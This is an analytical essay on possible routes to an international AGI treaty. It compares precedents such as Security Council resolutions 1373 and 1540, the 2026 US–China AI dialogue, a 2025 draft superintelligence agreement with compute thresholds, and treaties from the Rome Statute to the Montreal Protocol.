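The Energy Charter Treaty gives governments a reason to be careful about applying a treaty before ratifying it. Russia signed it in 1994 and applied it provisionally but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos for breaking it.

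Signatories of an AGI treaty could use provisional application to exchange incident reports and hire technical staff. It would help much less with licences and compulsory inspections, because most governments would need new laws before they could impose either on a company. American senators would probably also object if a president applied limits on AI training before the Senate had voted on them.

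### A binding Security Council resolution

Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Security Council make decisions that bind every member once it finds a threat to peace. The Council normally uses this power against a particular country or armed group, but in 2001 and 2004 it imposed general duties of the kind that states usually accept by treaty.

The Council adopted resolution 1373 unanimously on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on the United States, in a meeting that lasted about five minutes. It ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny terrorists shelter. Many of these duties came from a 1999 treaty that needed 22 ratifications to enter into force and had only four. The resolution made much of that treaty binding on all 189 UN members.

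Security Council Resolution 1540 requires every state to have laws to stop private groups from obtaining nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, including controls on exports and on dangerous materials. President George W. Bush asked for it in September 2003, and the Council adopted it unanimously seven months later, on 28 April 2004. The permanent members spent much of that time negotiating among themselves, and China insisted on removing a reference to intercepting shipments.

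Many governments accepted the aim of resolution 1540 but criticised the Council for legislating. At an open debate six days before the vote, India and others objected that 15 states were writing permanent rules for 191, although states normally choose which treaties to join. The Charter gave the Council powers for emergencies, but these rules were not tied to a particular crisis and had no end date. Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, added that the permanent members could impose duties on everyone else while their veto protected them from enforcement. Pakistan voted for the resolution after the sponsors changed the text.

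The sponsors replied that existing treaties dealt mainly with governments, and that a new treaty on private groups would take years. They had recent evidence of the danger, because the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had confessed that February to selling nuclear technology abroad. But acting quickly caused problems. Most states missed the first deadline for reporting on the laws that resolution 1540 required. Resolution 1373 did not define terrorism, so governments could use their own definitions, and some applied them to political opponents. A quick resolution that left AGI undefined would have the same weakness.

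The model suits AGI in one respect, because private companies do most of the development. The Council could order every state to make its developers report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The resolution would not need ratification by national parliaments or a vote in the US Senate, although many countries would need new laws to carry it out. The easiest version might be Dario Amodei's suggested ban on using AI to make biological weapons. States must already prevent private groups from making such weapons, whatever tools they use, so the ban would add little to existing law.

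However, a resolution modelled on resolution 1540 would not cover government projects. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as one "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", so a company building AGI for a defence ministry would be exempt. All five permanent members would also have to vote for the new resolution or abstain. The resolutions of 2001 and 2004 targeted terrorists and smugglers, whom all five feared, and no permanent member yet fears its own AI companies in that way.

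### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

Washington and Beijing took a first step towards a bilateral deal in September 2026, when they held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that week. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

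At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the US and China announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a separate channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) said the next round would be in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The American text calls the subject "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text calls it AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs and that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

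Bessent set out an agenda for the dialogue on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that it included sharing methods for testing models and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. A week later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

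Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved in the decision (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than Joe Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

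The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but the article mentions neither a military agreement nor the incident channel. So far the military commitment is known only from one official's description of a conversation, with no published text and no means of checking it.

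The two countries are also still competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

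A channel for warnings doesn't limit anything, but states have moved from one to a treaty very quickly before. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In July, they and the United Kingdom took less than two weeks to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The ban entered into force in October, and more than 100 other states eventually joined.

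The three governments could move so fast because they had already argued about a test ban for years, and because they dropped the question of inspections, on which they could not agree. They therefore allowed underground tests, which were difficult to detect from abroad. France and China refused to join, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. An American and Chinese deal on AGI could be just as quick if it covered only what each could observe without entering the other's laboratories. At present that might mean very large, declared data centres.

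### The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence

The most detailed plan for a deal led by the two countries is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a full treaty text with commentary. It came out in November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. The treaty is meant to halt progress before anyone builds AGI that could automate AI research, while letting people keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades.

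The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that governed the agreement. The council could admit other powerful states later, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. All countries could join the agreement itself. With only two council members at first, neither could outvote the other, so each would have a stronger position than in a typical UN agency. France, Russia and the United Kingdom would have no guaranteed seat.

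The limits depend on how much computing a developer uses to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The ban would start at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. It would be strict even by 2025 standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that January, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit.

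Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of their top speed, they would need about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴. A small hidden group of chips could therefore train a model that needed approval, but could hardly reach the prohibited level in a useful time.

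Better methods could still make small training runs dangerous, so the agreement would also forbid research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. This may be the hardest part to accept, because governments would have to ban the study of certain ideas, which are much harder to keep track of than chips.

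Members would enforce the agreement against outsiders by refusing to sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment. They could add economic sanctions and visa bans and, if those failed, disrupt an outsider's project. None of this would go through the Security Council. But France, Russia and the United Kingdom have nuclear weapons, and the plan does not make clear how far members could safely go in disrupting a project in one of those countries.

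Scher and colleagues argue that a pause by only the United States and China would not be enough for long. They estimate that a Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that someone else might catch up in a couple of years if both countries paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere. That would leave time to bring in other countries, though less than the median UN treaty takes.

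They acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, industry and financial markets would suffer, and some governments might abuse the new controls. They also concede that the political will does not exist and that progress in AI could make the plan less effective. Readers who put the risk of extinction far lower than they do may find these drawbacks too great. The draft is still useful to those readers because it shows how much a government would have to control to enforce a real halt.

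### Treaties that went ahead without great powers

The Rome Statute, the landmine ban and the nuclear weapons ban all took effect without several permanent members, but they differ greatly in what they achieved.

China and the United States voted against the Rome Statute in 1998, but 120 states voted for it. The International Criminal Court, which the statute created, has convicted several militia leaders, and in March 2025 the Philippines handed over its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, for trial. The Court can also prosecute citizens of countries that have not joined, if the crime took place in a country that accepts its authority. This allowed it to issue an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children.

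The Court has no police, however. Mongolia, a member, did not arrest Putin when he visited in September 2024. The United States has imposed sanctions on the Court's prosecutors and judges. Yet great powers seem willing to use the Court even though they refuse to obey it. The United States, China and Russia have all let the Security Council send it cases from countries that had not joined, first Sudan in 2005 and then Libya in 2011.

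An AGI treaty could follow the Court's approach to jurisdiction and apply to any developer that operated in a member's territory. An American company would then have to follow the rules in its European data centres, but not in its laboratories in California.

Canada launched talks on a treaty to ban landmines in October 1996, after negotiations under a consensus rule had produced only weak limits. It invited governments that already wanted a ban, and they adopted the treaty within a year. The treaty took effect in March 1999. France and the United Kingdom joined, but China, Russia and the United States did not. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and legal trade in mines has almost stopped. The treaty had some influence even on the United States, which moved closer to its rules for years without joining.

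Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed the limits of the mine-ban treaty. Russia laid mines on a very large scale, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to supply some to Ukraine. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland then left the treaty because they did not want to give up a weapon that a hostile neighbour was using. Members of an AGI treaty might also want to leave if a rival outside it was about to gain a decisive advantage.

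The nuclear weapons ban has done least to change what the great powers do. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, and more than 70 have joined, but no nuclear-armed state is among them and no country has dismantled a warhead because of it. Its supporters mainly wanted to make the weapons less acceptable, and some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make them. It may be too early to judge the ban by the number of warheads dismantled, but an AGI treaty that worked through stigma would need decades, and there might not be that much time.

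The landmine ban influenced countries that didn't join it, partly because mines were cheap weapons that a powerful army could do without. Governments value AGI far more, so a ban without the United States and China would probably have effects closer to those of the nuclear weapons ban.

### Why countries joined the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 started with 24 countries and the European Community, and every UN member has since joined. Its negotiators worried that factories making ozone-destroying chemicals would move to countries outside the treaty, so they required members to stop importing these chemicals from non-members by 1990. Members later agreed to stop exporting the chemicals to non-members from 1993. They also had to restrict imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators.

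A country that stayed out could lose both its suppliers and its customers. South Korea, which exported many such products, joined in 1992. Taiwan could not join, but it cut its use of the chemicals because the protocol let members exempt outsiders that followed its rules. An AGI treaty might use the same exemption for Taiwan's chip industry.

Countries had reasons to join besides the trade limits. China and India held out until members agreed in 1990 to create a fund that would help developing countries switch to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Substitutes were also becoming available, and the companies that sold them stood to gain from a worldwide ban.

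The protocol's founders had an advantage that would be hard to reproduce for AGI. The United States and Western Europe made most of the world's ozone-destroying chemicals, and both joined from the start. Members therefore largely controlled the chemicals they refused to trade with countries that needed them.

### Chips, markets and talent

A coalition without the United States and China would get its strongest leverage from the chip supply chain. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make machines, materials, memory and processors that neither the United States nor China can yet replace. If all four refused to supply them, both countries would struggle to expand their computing power. However, the chips already in American and Chinese data centres would keep working, and developers could go on improving their methods.

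The chip-making countries are also unlikely to try this against the United States. They rely on it for much of their defence, and ASML's most advanced machines contain American technology, which gives the US government a say over who can buy them. Several of these countries sided with the United States in November 2026. *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026) reports that Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and others signed an American-led declaration in which they promised to protect sensitive AI technology from "hostile actors". The Netherlands and Germany were due to sign the following week. According to *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), the partners agreed to treat the security of AI supply chains as a shared task.

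A coalition led by the United States would have much more power over China, but perhaps not for long. Bessent told CNBC that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it is allowed to buy, because it wanted to develop its own. AsiaOne reports that he thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind. If he is right, export limits will keep hurting China for some time, but they also give it a reason to stop relying on American chips. China can also retaliate. After the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need.

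Access to markets would give a coalition a different kind of leverage. American developers want to sell in Europe, India, Japan and Brazil, and governments there could admit only models that had passed certain tests. Lawyers and researchers disagree about how far this would change the models themselves. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues describe both views in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). One is that a company can train a single model and cheaply write extra documents for strict markets, so European rules need not affect anyone else. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and separate models for each market would cost so much that companies will use the European standard everywhere.

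The second view seems more plausible for safety testing, since a model tested for Europe has been tested for users everywhere. It is less persuasive for a ban on building AGI, because a company could train a forbidden system in the United States, use it privately for research and never offer it to European customers.

The likely members of a coalition also have few strong rules to combine. Schwab and colleagues examined rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no leading developer. The rules covered risk assessment, model testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had rules in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to have their models evaluated. The prohibitions addressed uses of AI nearly four times as often as they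 addressed the capabilities of AI systems.

On this evidence, a coalition's first job would be to pass similar laws at home. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can close many of these gaps before agreeing internationally on which capabilities to forbid. They also cite Anton Leicht, who argues more pessimistically that countries without a leading developer cannot restrain the companies that build these models and should concentrate on how people use the models.

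Talent gives a coalition the least leverage. Many leading researchers work outside their home countries, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But democracies rarely forbid their citizens to take jobs abroad, and American companies can pay more than almost any government. A coalition could try to attract researchers with well-funded work on safety, which would be worth doing anyway but would not stop anyone else from building AGI.

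Trade limits could also push poorer countries towards China. Roytburg reports that China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization started in July 2026 with 29 members, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, one of the founders, told the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". The Montreal Protocol's members overcame similar suspicion by offering money. An AI coalition would probably have to offer computing power and models as well.

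### The UN tax convention

Talks on a UN tax convention are a test of whether negotiations can continue after the United States walks out. Developing countries, led by those in Africa, wanted the UN to write global tax rules in place of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In December 2024 the General Assembly approved the terms for the talks by 119 votes to 9, with 43 abstentions, and the United Kingdom and the United States were among the nine against.

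The American delegation left the first meeting of the tax negotiations in February 2025 and invited others to follow. None did, and even governments that had voted against the talks stayed to influence the text. Negotiators have until late 2027 to finish a framework convention and two protocols, one on taxing services sold across borders and one on tax disputes. They are working on all three at once in the hope of avoiding the usual wait for binding detail. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI.

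Other countries may find it easier to finish a treaty text without the United States than to apply it to American companies. In June 2025 the other G7 members agreed to exempt American multinationals from parts of a global minimum tax negotiated at the OECD. Congress had been considering higher taxes on investors from countries that applied the tax. A government that enforced an AGI treaty against OpenAI or Google could expect similar pressure.

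### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention may not be the quickest route to binding rules, even though it already exists. It needs only five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council members, but none of its signatories ratified it in the first year after it opened for signature in September 2024. Signing was easier, and Canada and Japan soon joined the signatories.

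The convention is mainly about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It requires governments to assess and reduce the risks of AI systems but sets no limits on how powerful a system may be. Its members could add such limits only through a protocol.

It is also far from global. Eleven countries outside the Council helped to negotiate it, five of them in Latin America and the rest rich, according to Schwab and colleagues. No African country took part, nor did China or India. Russia was also absent, because the Council expelled it in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. Once the convention is in force, a country that did not help to negotiate it can join only if all the parties agree, so any one of them could keep China out.
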